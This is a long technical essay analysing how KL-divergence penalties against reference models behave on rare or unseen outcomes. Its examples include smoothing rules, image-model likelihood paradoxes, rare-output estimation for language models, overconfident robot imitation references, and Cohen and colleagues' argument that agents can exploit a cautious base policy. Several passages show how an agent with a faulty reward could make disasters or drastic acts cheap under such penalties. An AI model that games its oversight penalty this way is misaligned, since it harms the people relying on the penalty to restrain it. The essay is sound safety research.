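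The data also don't determine how many unseen outcomes there are. Shakespeare's surviving works contain 31,534 different words. Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated that he knew at least about 35,000 more and explained that no upper bound is possible. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) treats the number of unseen symbols and their total probability as separate quantities to estimate.

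An equal split gives a trivial novelty and a catastrophe the same probability, and therefore the same penalty. Suppose the 1,000 observations are daily summaries of a house under its old thermostat, and neither "a parcel in the hall" nor "a gas explosion" appears among them. At the outcome level, each carries a penalty of 16.8 nats. More careful counting can't separate them, because both counts are zero. Orlitsky and Suresh call an estimator "natural" if it gives equal probability to all outcomes seen equally often. They proved that even a statistician who knew all the true probabilities, but not which outcome each belonged to, could do no better than a natural estimator.

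To distinguish the parcel from the explosion, the designers have to supply the prior measure π themselves. This is a distribution over unseen outcomes, chosen on grounds other than their frequencies. Equal division among cells is one choice, but it makes the penalty depend on how outcomes are described. Describing a disaster in more detail than other unseen outcomes lowers the penalty for causing it. If a single cell among the million covers all gas explosions, the penalty for causing one is 16.8 nats. If the designers record explosions by room, hour and cause, so that 10,000 of the million cells describe one, the penalty for causing an explosion of any kind is 7.6 nats.

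Good statistical performance is little evidence that π is right for a very rare outcome. The usual score weights errors by how often each outcome occurs, so an error on a very rare one hardly affects it. If an explosion has a true probability of one in a million and the reference overrates it by a factor of 1,000, the score worsens by about 0.001 nats. Underrating it by the same factor worsens the score by less than 0.00001 nats. If an agent makes the explosion certain, its penalty is 6.9 nats too small when the reference overrates the explosion and 6.9 nats too large when the reference underrates it.

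Han and colleagues' estimator beat the Good–Turing method in their tests, and they proved that its error is close to the best achievable by any estimator that doesn't know which outcome has which probability. For that proof, they add a small constant to the estimated count of every unseen outcome, because its estimated probability could otherwise be exponentially small. With a million cells, the proof works equally well with a constant of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹². That choice can change the penalty for a particular unseen outcome by up to 13.8 nats, yet they found that omitting the constant had little effect on measured performance.

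### Backing off to a coarser model

Many unseen outcomes consist of parts that have occurred separately. When a combination has never been recorded, back-off estimates its probability from a simpler model of its parts. Meilă (2023), in *Lecture Notes III*, describes this approach as mixing with simpler models. In the three-sentence example, add-one smoothing makes "Moby" as likely as "read" after "Cher", because neither occurred there. Backing off to single-word frequencies makes "read" three times as likely as "Moby", because "read" appears three times in the text and "Moby" once.

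To divide the Good–Turing share among unseen pairs of words, Gale and Sampson recommend multiplying the probabilities of the two words in each pair, then rescaling so that all unseen pairs together receive the estimated total. They did the same for types of noun phrase in 34,204 examples of written English, estimating the probability of each unseen type from the frequencies of its grammatical features. Their grammatical scheme allowed 1,944 types, of which 74 occurred. Twelve of those occurred once, so the Good–Turing share for all unseen types together was 12/34,204, or 0.035 per cent.

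| Unseen type of noun phrase | Probability | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Any type, under an equal split | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 15.5 nats |
| As in "my son *and he* were room-mates" | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 nats |
| A name built on "you", as in the business name "Slender You" | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.3 nats |
| A plural exclamation headed by an adjective, as in "These dead!" | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 20.6 nats |

The ranking roughly matches intuition. Gale and Sampson had no true probabilities to check it against, and they expected errors in individual cases because the method treats the parts as independent. For example, it gives "the if" too high a probability because both words are common, although grammar rarely allows "if" directly after "the".

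This kind of error could be dangerous in an outcome-level reference. Suppose a boiler's gas valve is open in 30 per cent of readings and its flame is out in 20 per cent, but a safety cut-out has always prevented both at once. Multiplying the frequencies gives 6 per cent before rescaling, so the combination receives a large part of the probability set aside for unseen outcomes. It is missing from the record because the cut-out was installed to prevent it, yet the reference gives it one of the smallest divergence penalties of any unseen outcome.

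Back-off divides the probability for unseen outcomes according to how familiar their parts are, rather than equally. A strange but harmless outcome can therefore receive a much larger penalty than a disaster made of ordinary components. If designers want the penalty to reflect harm, they must build harm into the prior measure, for instance by deliberately setting probabilities for outcomes they have thought of. Neural networks generally use none of these formulas, and their architecture and training determine how they divide the probability.

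### Tails of continuous quantities

For a quantity such as temperature or voltage, the reference model is usually a curve fitted to data. The curve extends beyond the data, so its shape determines the penalty for values that nobody has observed. If z is the distance from the centre in units of the curve's scale, a Gaussian, or bell curve, has density proportional to exp(−z²/2). A Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom looks similar near the middle but has heavier tails, with density proportional to (1 + z²/3)⁻².

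Ten units from the centre, the Gaussian's log-density is 50 nats below its peak and the Student t's is about 7.1 nats below. An agent that holds the quantity in a narrow band there has a divergence larger by that amount than one that holds it in an equally narrow band at the centre. At β = 0.1, the extra reward needed to offset the difference is 5 under the Gaussian and 0.71 under the Student t.

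Moderate amounts of data may barely distinguish a Gaussian from a Student t. If the readings really come from a Gaussian, each one adds only about 0.04 nats of evidence, on average, for it over the best-matching Student t. Fifty readings typically give odds of around 8 to 1 for the Gaussian, and almost none of them fall more than three units from the centre.

More data would settle that comparison but would not determine the tail probabilities. A mixture could draw from the Gaussian 99.99 per cent of the time and from the Student t the rest. In 1,000 readings, the Student t would supply a tenth of one reading on average, so we couldn't use that record to distinguish the mixture from a pure Gaussian. Yet under the mixture, the penalty ten units out is only 16.4 nats higher than at the peak, compared with 50 nats under the Gaussian.

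Mossel and Ohannessian extended their impossibility result to this setting, showing that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every continuous distribution when estimating the probability that the next reading will exceed the largest so far. Statisticians who study extreme floods or losses deal with this by assuming that the tail has a regular shape. The designers of a reference model make the same kind of assumption when they choose a curve, even if they choose it only because it fits the middle of the data well.

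## Do neural models give unfamiliar outcomes too much probability or too little?

Most current reference models are neural networks, which have no hand-chosen smoothing constant. The softmax gives every token some probability, but the network's weights determine how much goes to sequences absent from the training text. Every prediction uses the same weights, so when training raises the score of "bridge" after "the engineers inspected the", it also raises that score after many similar phrases, including some that never appeared in training. The probability of an unseen sequence therefore depends on which contexts the network treats as similar, which in turn depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the length of training.

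The training data only weakly constrain the probabilities that neural models give unfamiliar outcomes. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, adjusts the weights to raise the average log-probability of the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, which is an average over what really occurs. An outcome that never occurs affects the score only because the probabilities have to sum to one. As with the smoothing rules, a large error on a very rare outcome hardly affects the score.

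In text, small amounts of misplaced probability add up over many tokens. If a language model gives nonsensical tokens a combined probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, its training loss rises by about 0.001 nats per token. A 100-token answer then has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing some nonsense, so an agent that always includes some can incur an action-level penalty of only 2.4 nats.

### Calibration for events that never happened

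We can check the calibration of even very small probabilities by pooling events of different kinds. Suppose a reference gives each of 1,000 outcomes a probability of one in a million. If the reference is well calibrated, we should see about 1,000 of these outcomes in total over a million trials.

Passing this test is weak evidence about any single outcome in the pool. If one of the thousand is an explosion with a true probability of one in a billion, the expected total falls from 1,000 to 999, while chance typically moves the observed total by about 32. The reference therefore passes, even though its penalty for the explosion is 6.9 nats too small. The test also covers only circumstances like those in the test set. We would have to know the true probability of an outcome in the tail to check the one the reference gives it.

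### Rare sentences and garbled ones

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made an artificial language for which they could compute the exact probability of any string. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated whatever it generated as the language. They then trained new GPT-2 models of several sizes and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, on a million sentences from this language. They compared each new network's log-probabilities with the true values on 500,000 fresh sentences.

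The new networks gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer. Some shortfall was inevitable, because the average of ln(model probability / true probability) over sentences drawn from the source is the negative of a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. But this doesn't mean the error has to be worse for rarer sentences. The errors on long sentences were also larger than expected from the average error per token.

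After about five passes through the data, the medium GPT-2 had almost exactly the right probabilities for its training sentences, common and rare alike. It still gave too little probability to unseen sentences with the same true probabilities. With 30 million training sentences instead of one million, the error shrank at first and then levelled off.

LeBrun and colleagues looked for the missing probability by applying up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. This produced 15 million strings, mostly malformed. The GPT-2 trained on 30 million sentences still gave rare valid sentences too little probability, but it gave heavily edited strings too much, even where the source gave both the same probability. It also gave too much probability to strings of random tokens.

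These networks are very small by current standards. Their source was a network of the same family, which should make its probabilities easier to learn than those of real language. LeBrun and colleagues found larger errors when they made the source more predictable, and suspect that natural language has more structure than their source. Starting from pretrained versions of GPT-2 did not remove the underestimation.

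If a base policy errs in the same way, an action-level penalty is too high for unusual but sensible text and too low for nonsense. For example, if a sensible answer and a garbled one each have a true probability of one in a trillion under the trusted policy, each should receive a penalty of 27.6 nats. If the base policy underestimates the first probability by a factor of 100 and overestimates the second by the same factor, the penalties are 32.2 and 23.0 nats. At β = 0.1, the sensible answer then needs 0.92 more reward than the garbled one to offset its larger penalty. The factor of 100 is illustrative, but the directions of the two errors match the experiment.

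A network trained in the same way on sequences of world states might also give too little probability to rare but possible sequences and too much to incoherent ones, though this is an inference. Many incoherent sequences would be physically impossible, so an agent couldn't exploit their low penalty. The penalty for rare but possible sequences would still be too high.

### Photographs and house numbers

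Image models are a more striking example of too much probability. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Glow is a normalising flow, a network that turns random numbers into an image through reversible steps, so a program can compute the exact probability density of any image. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood divided by the 3,072 numbers that make up an image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

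A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher probability to images of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers scored 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, where lower means more probable. Over a whole image, the difference is about 2,290 nats. Images of a single flat colour scored lowest, at 0.589. Two other kinds of model also gave the house numbers higher probability, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

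A density can be very high over a region too small to contain much probability, but this doesn't account for the whole effect. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) used a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel and assigns probabilities rather than densities to discrete pixel values. The model scored 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on the house numbers, so its average log-probability was about 2,100 nats per image higher on the house numbers.

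One explanation is that simple images are easy to predict. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an image's complexity by the size of its losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9 across a dozen data sets. When they made images of random noise coarser, the likelihood rose at each step. Subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood largely removed the effect. Likelihood alone scored 0.083 at detecting images of house numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the corrected measure scored 0.950.

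Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to local detail. They trained a second model that predicted each pixel only from neighbours up to three pixels away. It scored 3.25 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly worse than the full model, and 2.13 on the house numbers, the same as the full model. Most of the likelihood seems to depend on smooth surfaces and edges, which both collections share, and very little on whether the picture shows a horse or a number.

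Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show that even a perfect model can rank the collections this way. If images come from a distribution P and the model is Q, then

average of ln Q(x) under P = −D(P‖Q) − H(P),

where H(P) is the entropy of P, a measure of its variety. House numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, so their average likelihood can be higher even if they diverge further from the model. Model error probably plays a part too. If the two collections have no images in common, a perfect model of one would give the other zero probability, and the networks don't.

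### High density without samples

Despite these likelihoods, Nalisnick and colleagues never saw the CIFAR-10 model generate anything resembling a house number. Their second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), addresses this. For example, nearly all samples from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, lie about 55 units from the centre. The log density is about 1,536 nats higher at the centre, but there is vastly more space 55 units out.

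The typical set is the region from which nearly all samples come. The paper proposes checking whether an input's log-likelihood is close to the usual value for the training data, so a value far above that is suspicious. The test detected several of the difficult cases, but its success varied greatly between models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that unfamiliar data can have an ordinary likelihood by coincidence, if lower entropy offsets a larger divergence.

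*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes how a trained model could come to have such regions. Suppose familiar data fill a thin sheet in three dimensions, and one sample in a million comes from a thin thread far away. If the sheet and the thread are each a billionth as thick as they are long, the density at the middle of the thread is about 1,000 times the density at the middle of the sheet.

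The KL penalty then depends on how precisely the agent controls the outcome. An agent whose outcomes always fall on the thread, distributed as the model predicts, incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats. If the agent keeps the outcome within a region much smaller than the thickness, its penalty is 6.9 nats lower on the thread than in an equally small region of the sheet.

### The shape of the starting distribution

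A flow starts from a simple distribution of random numbers, called its prior, which is usually a single Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a single Gaussian is a poor match for data in separate clusters. The flow's reversible steps can stretch one connected region but can't split it, so a bridge of high density remains between the clusters. In a two-dimensional example, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for familiar points and −4.87 for points in the empty space between clusters. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the average for that empty space fell to −40.11.

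The same happened with images of trousers and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Replacing the single Gaussian with two, one for each kind of clothing, lowered the log-likelihood of handwritten digits by about 1,300 in Glow and about 1,170 in another type of model. Neither version was trained on digits, so a design choice that the data didn't dictate changed the score of an unfamiliar input by more than 1,000. Using a single Gaussian can't be the only reason digits scored highly, because models with one still gave them high likelihoods when the training set contained only one kind of clothing.

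The explanations overlap more than they conflict. Simplicity and local detail explain which unfamiliar images get high scores, the typical set explains why the model doesn't generate them, and the choice of prior shows that the scores depend on the model's design as well as its data.

### What a penalty would do with these likelihoods

As a measure of unfamiliarity, −ln Q(x) alone would give house numbers a lower score than the photographs the model had learned from, and a blank image the lowest score of all. The score would also depend on how the designers describe the outcome. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that re-expressing the same data changes densities, so even an exact model doesn't reliably pick out anomalies. KL divergence does not have this problem, because a reversible change of variables alters the densities of P and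 Q by the same factor.

The full divergence also corrects for simplicity, because it subtracts the agent's own entropy. Nobody knows the entropy of real photographs exactly, but it can't exceed the average score of any model. A flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on images of house numbers scored 2.057 on new ones, and Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN scored 3.12 on CIFAR-10. Subtracting these scores from Glow's gives minimum values for the divergence.

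| What the agent produces | Average −ln Q under Glow trained on CIFAR-10 (nats) | Full KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied photographs like those in CIFAR-10 | 7,380 | at least 730 |
| Varied house numbers | 5,090 | at least 710 |
| One blank image every time | 1,250 | 1,250 |

The blank image loses most of its advantage because an agent that always produces it has no entropy to subtract. The same is true of any agent that always produces one exact image, so among such agents the simplest image still has the lowest penalty. Even familiar photographs have a divergence of at least 730 nats, so the reference model is a poor fit to the kind of image it was trained on. The figures for house numbers and familiar photographs are both lower limits, so they don't show which has the larger divergence.

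These experiments concern images, not the behaviour of agents. They would be relevant to an outcome-level penalty if the reference were a learned model of what a robot's camera sees. If the penalty were −ln Q(x) alone, the robot could then reduce it by covering the lens. Extending the results from images to world states is an inference, and it may depend on how the reference represents the world. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the effect is rare in tabular data. A reference built on a short list of sensor readings is more like a table than a photograph.

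Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, reports that flow models still often give unfamiliar images unexpectedly high likelihoods. To lower these likelihoods, he compares each image with stored familiar examples and distorts it more the less it resembles them. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats the effect as making likelihood scores less reliable.

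### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Even if the reference model's probabilities are sound, the designers may not know the probability that the penalty depends on. A language model gives the probability of an exact string directly, but the probability of a whole class of answers, such as all those that help someone build a weapon, is a sum over far too many strings to list. Ordinary sampling barely distinguishes one tiny total from another, as with events missing from a record.

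Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token a model's top choice. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each to find the true frequencies. They chose tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

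Importance sampling worked better than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then reweights the results to correct for this. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that produces the output. One version splits the model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

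The pairing assumes that the two parts are independent, as the back-off model did with the boiler's valve and flame. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, so the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. An overestimate makes the penalty too small. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into stages and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so a one-in-a-billion event might become nine stages, each with a probability of about one in ten.

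The scoring rule can also favour overestimates. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate too low by a factor of 1,000 has a loss of about 992, and one too high by the same factor has a loss of about 6. In a divergence penalty, either error amounts to 6.9 nats. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output to minimise this loss, so the adjustment favoured erring on the high side.

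Their probabilities are also averages over inputs, while an action-level penalty usually depends on the probability given a particular prompt. Their models always output the top-scoring token, so a frequency of one in a billion means that the token is certain on one input in a billion and impossible on the rest. An agent penalised for departing from such a model could produce the token without penalty on the rare input, but would incur an infinite penalty for producing it on any other. Ordinary random sampling makes the contrast less extreme, but an output with a low average probability can still be probable enough on some prompts to incur only a small penalty.

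Later work applies similar methods to larger models and longer outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt techniques from statistical physics to estimate the probabilities of rare events and study how they arise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), written with language-model agents in mind, considers events that a fixed model may reach at some point in a long output. It notes that a predictor of the event is hard to train because an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

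*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution lead to severe responses in ten open-weight models and some proprietary ones. The researchers claim accuracy only in the range where they also sampled directly, and there the two results agreed closely. All these methods measure how likely the model is to produce an output, so an accurate estimate can reproduce the model's error about how often people would do the same thing.

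## When does an overconfident reference make ordinary novelty too expensive?

In robot control, a reference model can give sensible actions so little probability that the divergence penalty exceeds a thousand nats. A robot's action is usually a list of numbers, such as a target angle for each joint. Engineers often record an expert doing a task, train a neural network to imitate the recordings, and penalise the robot for departing from that network while it practises on its own. For each situation, the network produces a Gaussian distribution over actions. The mean is its prediction of the expert's action, and the variance is its uncertainty about that prediction.

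Rudner, Lu and colleagues found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022, first presented in 2021) that this variance tends to shrink towards zero in situations the expert never visited. It ought to grow there, because the network has no evidence about what the expert would have done. The penalty in their experiments applies to actions, not to the resulting world states.

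### How a narrow Gaussian inflates the penalty

Suppose the agent's action has mean μ_P and standard deviation σ_P, and the reference's has mean μ_Q and standard deviation σ_Q. The KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = ln(σ_Q/σ_P) + ( σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)² ) / (2σ_Q²) − 1/2.

Suppose an action normally lies between −1 and 1, the agent's mean is 0.5 away from the reference's, and the agent's standard deviation is 0.1. If the reference's standard deviation is 1, the three terms of the KL divergence are 2.30, 0.13 and −0.5, so the penalty is 1.9 nats. If it is 0.01, the terms are −2.30, 1,300 and −0.5, so the penalty is 1,297 nats. At β = 0.1, the agent would need an extra reward of about 130 to offset the larger penalty.

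A Gaussian reference gives every number a positive density, so the penalty is finite in both cases. An engineer who checked only for exact zeros would find nothing wrong.

| Reference's standard deviation | Reference's variance | Penalty (nats) | Slope of the penalty (nats per unit of action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.07 | 0.005 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 128 | 500 |
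| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

The last column shows how fast the penalty rises as the agent's mean moves further from the reference's. Differentiating the formula with respect to μ_P gives (μ_P − μ_Q)/σ_Q², so the slope is inversely proportional to the reference's variance. Each small training step follows the slope of the reward minus β times the slope of the penalty. Rudner and colleagues prove that, at a fixed distance from the reference's mean, the gradient of the agent's training objective grows without limit as the reference's variance approaches zero.

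The formula for the optimal agent leads to the same conclusion. If the reward rises steadily by g for each unit of action, the optimal agent's mean differs from the reference's by gσ_Q²/β, where σ_Q is the reference's standard deviation. With g = 1 and β = 0.1, the difference is 0.1 when σ_Q is 0.1, but only 0.001 when σ_Q is 0.01. The optimal agent also has the same standard deviation as the reference, so if the reference is narrow, the agent tries a narrower range of actions and may miss better ones.

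### Confident guesses in unfamiliar places

In a simulated door-opening task, a network trained on an expert's demonstrations had fairly small predictive variance along the expert's paths and close to zero elsewhere. Away from the demonstrations, the variance kept falling as training went on. Rudner and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to the network's limited capacity, which training directs towards fitting the demonstrations. As with other neural models, the training data hardly constrain the network's predictions in unfamiliar situations, so its variance there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

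The network's mean is just as unreliable in those places. Suppose an expert always grasps the door handle at the first attempt, so no recording shows a missed grasp. The network still produces a mean for that situation, perhaps to keep pushing forward, and assigns it near-certainty. An agent that has learned to pull back and try again incurs an enormous penalty, while one that keeps pushing incurs almost none. Because the penalty is for departing from the reference's mean rather than for being somewhere new, it pulls the agent towards bad actions in the situations where it needs to learn something the expert never demonstrated.

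### Two tests of the variance

To test the effect on learning, Rudner and colleagues trained agents on simulated locomotion tasks. They fixed the reference's mean function, which was good enough to achieve 60 per cent of the best performance, and gave the reference the same variance in every situation: 0.001, 0.005 or 0.01. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, made training unstable, and caused returns to rise more slowly or collapse. Values below 0.001 made the gradients too large for the computer's arithmetic. The experiment shows that a narrow reference can harm learning, but because the variance didn't change between situations, it doesn't isolate the effect of narrowness in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

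In a test on the door-opening task, agents controlled a simulated five-fingered hand and received a reward only for success. All the references had the same mean function, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time, and differed only in their variances. With variances from neural networks, agents succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time and eventually got worse. With a variance that grew with distance from the demonstrations, they succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time.

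The agents with neural variances did much worse than the shared mean function would have done on its own. An ideal optimiser should have avoided this, because copying the reference incurs no penalty and earns the reference's reward. The failure therefore seems to come from both the penalty for departing from the reference and the training process, which very steep gradients can destabilise. The comparison covers only one task.

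### A reference that widens away from its data

The remedy that Rudner and colleagues propose is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the action in a new situation from the demonstrations, giving more weight to similar ones. A function called a kernel, k, measures the similarity. If S is the set of demonstrated situations, the variance in a new situation s is

k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s).

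The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is how much the demonstrations reduce it. Far from every demonstration, the similarities approach zero, so the second term does too, and the variance returns to its starting value.

With a single noiseless demonstration, a starting variance of 1 and a common bell-shaped kernel, the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²), where d is in units of the kernel's length scale. At a distance of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the agent in the earlier example incurs a penalty of 12.6 nats. The penalty is 1.8 nats at a distance of 1, where the standard deviation is 0.8, and 1.9 nats at a distance of 3, where the standard deviation is almost 1. The penalty therefore constrains the agent tightly only near the expert's demonstration.

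On three simulated locomotion tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, agents with this reference outperformed every other method in the comparison. On two tasks for the simulated hand, turning a pen and opening a door, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each, they did at least as well as the alternatives. They opened the door 90 per cent of the time after 100,000 interactions with the simulator. The previous leading method, AWAC, which limits divergence only indirectly, needed four times as many interactions. Most other methods learned nothing useful.

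On one locomotion task with all 15 demonstrations, neural references that estimated uncertainty with ensembles of networks or random dropout, two standard methods, were competitive with the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process still achieved the highest return, and it did as well with one demonstration as with 15.

The main drawback is computation. With 15,000 demonstrated data points, a round of training took 47 seconds, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. The time to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of points, so running a Gaussian process directly on a data set as large as a language model's training text would be impractical.

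### Floors, heavier tails and entropy bonuses

A simpler repair would be to set a minimum variance. Rudner and colleagues judge this insufficient, because a minimum keeps the penalty from growing without limit but doesn't make the variance increase with distance from the demonstrations. The reference can be as confident in a baseless guess as in a well-documented action, so the penalty still pushes the agent strongly towards the guess.

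Their neural references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, including those that led to success rates of 20 per cent or less on the door task. At that variance, an error of 0.5 in one component of the action adds 12.5 nats to the penalty. The penalties for independent components add up, so the same error in all 28 components of a hand's action would add 350 nats. A higher minimum would weaken the pull towards bad guesses, but also the useful pull near the demonstrations. The experiments tested only one minimum, so they don't show how well a carefully tuned one would work.

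Heavier tails help somewhat. The log-density of a Laplace distribution falls linearly on either side of its peak, instead of quadratically like a Gaussian's, so the gradient grows as one over the scale, not one over its square. In the earlier example, a Laplace reference with a scale of 0.01 gives a penalty of 47 nats, compared with 1,297 for a Gaussian with that standard deviation. But the network still has to set the scale. In Rudner and colleagues' tests, agents with a Laplace reference did slightly better on one locomotion task than agents with no demonstrations, and learned no meaningful behaviour on the door or pen tasks.

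An entropy bonus rewards the network during its own training for spreading its probability more widely. This reduced the collapse, but the variance was still high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, except in isolated patches. This is probably because the training program computes the bonus only in demonstrated situations, so nothing directly widens the distribution in new ones. Penalising large network weights didn't solve the problem either, and a strong penalty made the network fit the demonstrations badly.

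### Later work with robots

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) describe a similar problem in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. They say the behaviour of ordinary Gaussian policy networks is undefined away from the data, and that actions typically run to the limits of the permitted range. They instead use a neural network whose last layer has periodic functions. This network behaves approximately like a Gaussian process, so its predictions return to a broad starting distribution far from the demonstrations. Unlike Rudner and colleagues, they also applied their method to camera images.

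Their evidence on the importance of variance is mixed. When they tried an ordinary network in their own method, they could not complete the comparison because its log-probabilities varied so wildly. They also tested two other imitation algorithms with a penalty for departing from a reference network trained on the demonstrations. Ordinary networks improved early performance, and the new networks also improved performance, but neither made training fully stable. A better reference therefore doesn't remove every source of instability.

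Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*. They trained pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots, further on expert demonstrations and froze its weights. They then trained a small network of the widening type and averaged its actions with pi-0.5's. The combination matched or improved on pi-0.5 in all six simulated manipulation tasks and achieved at least 90 per cent success on five. On a threading task, success rose from 14 to 92 per cent. A real robot using the method to push a cube along a track came close to perfect performance after about 28 minutes of practice.

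These results show that a widening reference works with current robot models, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from its variance, because the method also uses the small network to compute the reward. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probability for an action to a uniform distribution's. In familiar situations, it is positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar situations, it is close to zero for every action, which encourages the robot to return to familiar ones without specifying how. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less efficient with few demonstrations and that it reinforces an expert's bad habits, such as hesitation.

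Other recent methods change the form of the reference or the penalty. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) turns a limit on KL divergence in each situation into a limit on the distance between the agent's and the reference's mean actions, assuming Gaussian policies and a fixed standard deviation for the agent. If the reference's standard deviation is fixed too, it can't shrink toward zero, but it also can't indicate that a situation is unfamiliar. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which builds an action from random noise in many steps and can represent several distinct good actions. It sums the penalty over those steps. The paper's theorem shows that the optimal policy is the same as under the ordinary penalty, so the new calculation doesn't correct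 a reference that is wrong about unfamiliar situations.

Language models have a related problem. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty on each token by a measure of the reference's certainty, so the agent can explore more freely where the reference is unsure. This outperformed the standard penalty in the paper's experiments. But the penalty still gets a large weight where the reference is wrongly certain, and the paper acknowledges that the method doesn't address overconfidence.

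### What a wide reference permits

The robot experiments measured learning speed, success and return, but not whether the agent avoided harmful actions in unfamiliar situations. A wide reference does little to prevent such actions. With a standard deviation of 1, moving the agent's mean from the centre of the range to its extreme adds only 0.5 nats of divergence, which an extra reward of 0.05 offsets at β = 0.1. In a simulator, where a violent movement may waste only a few steps, this freedom helps the agent learn. On a real machine, the same reference would penalize a violent movement in an unfamiliar situation only slightly more than a gentle one.

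## Why can a cautious Bayesian reference make drastic behaviour cheap?

The robot controllers in the previous experiments struggled because their reference networks were too confident in unfamiliar situations. A more cautious reference would leave some probability on many different acts when it can't predict what a person would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent with a faulty reward can exploit this caution. Acts that no human demonstrator would perform can keep enough probability under the reference to incur only a modest divergence penalty. The peer-reviewed version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and its results concern action-level penalties.

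### Two coins

Designers usually train a base policy to predict what a trusted demonstrator, such as a group of human operators, would do. They then penalise the agent for departing from the base policy and hope that this also keeps its behaviour close to the demonstrator's.

Cohen and colleagues use two coins to prove that an agent close to the base policy may still be far from the trusted policy, even when the base policy closely approximates the trusted one. The trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads. The base policy is a coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time, and the agent copies it exactly. The agent's divergence from the base policy is therefore zero, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base policy is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. But the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes lands heads and the trusted policy never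 does. Making heads rarer in the base policy and its copy brings the 0.01 as close to zero as we like, but the agent's divergence from the trusted policy stays infinite as long as heads is possible.

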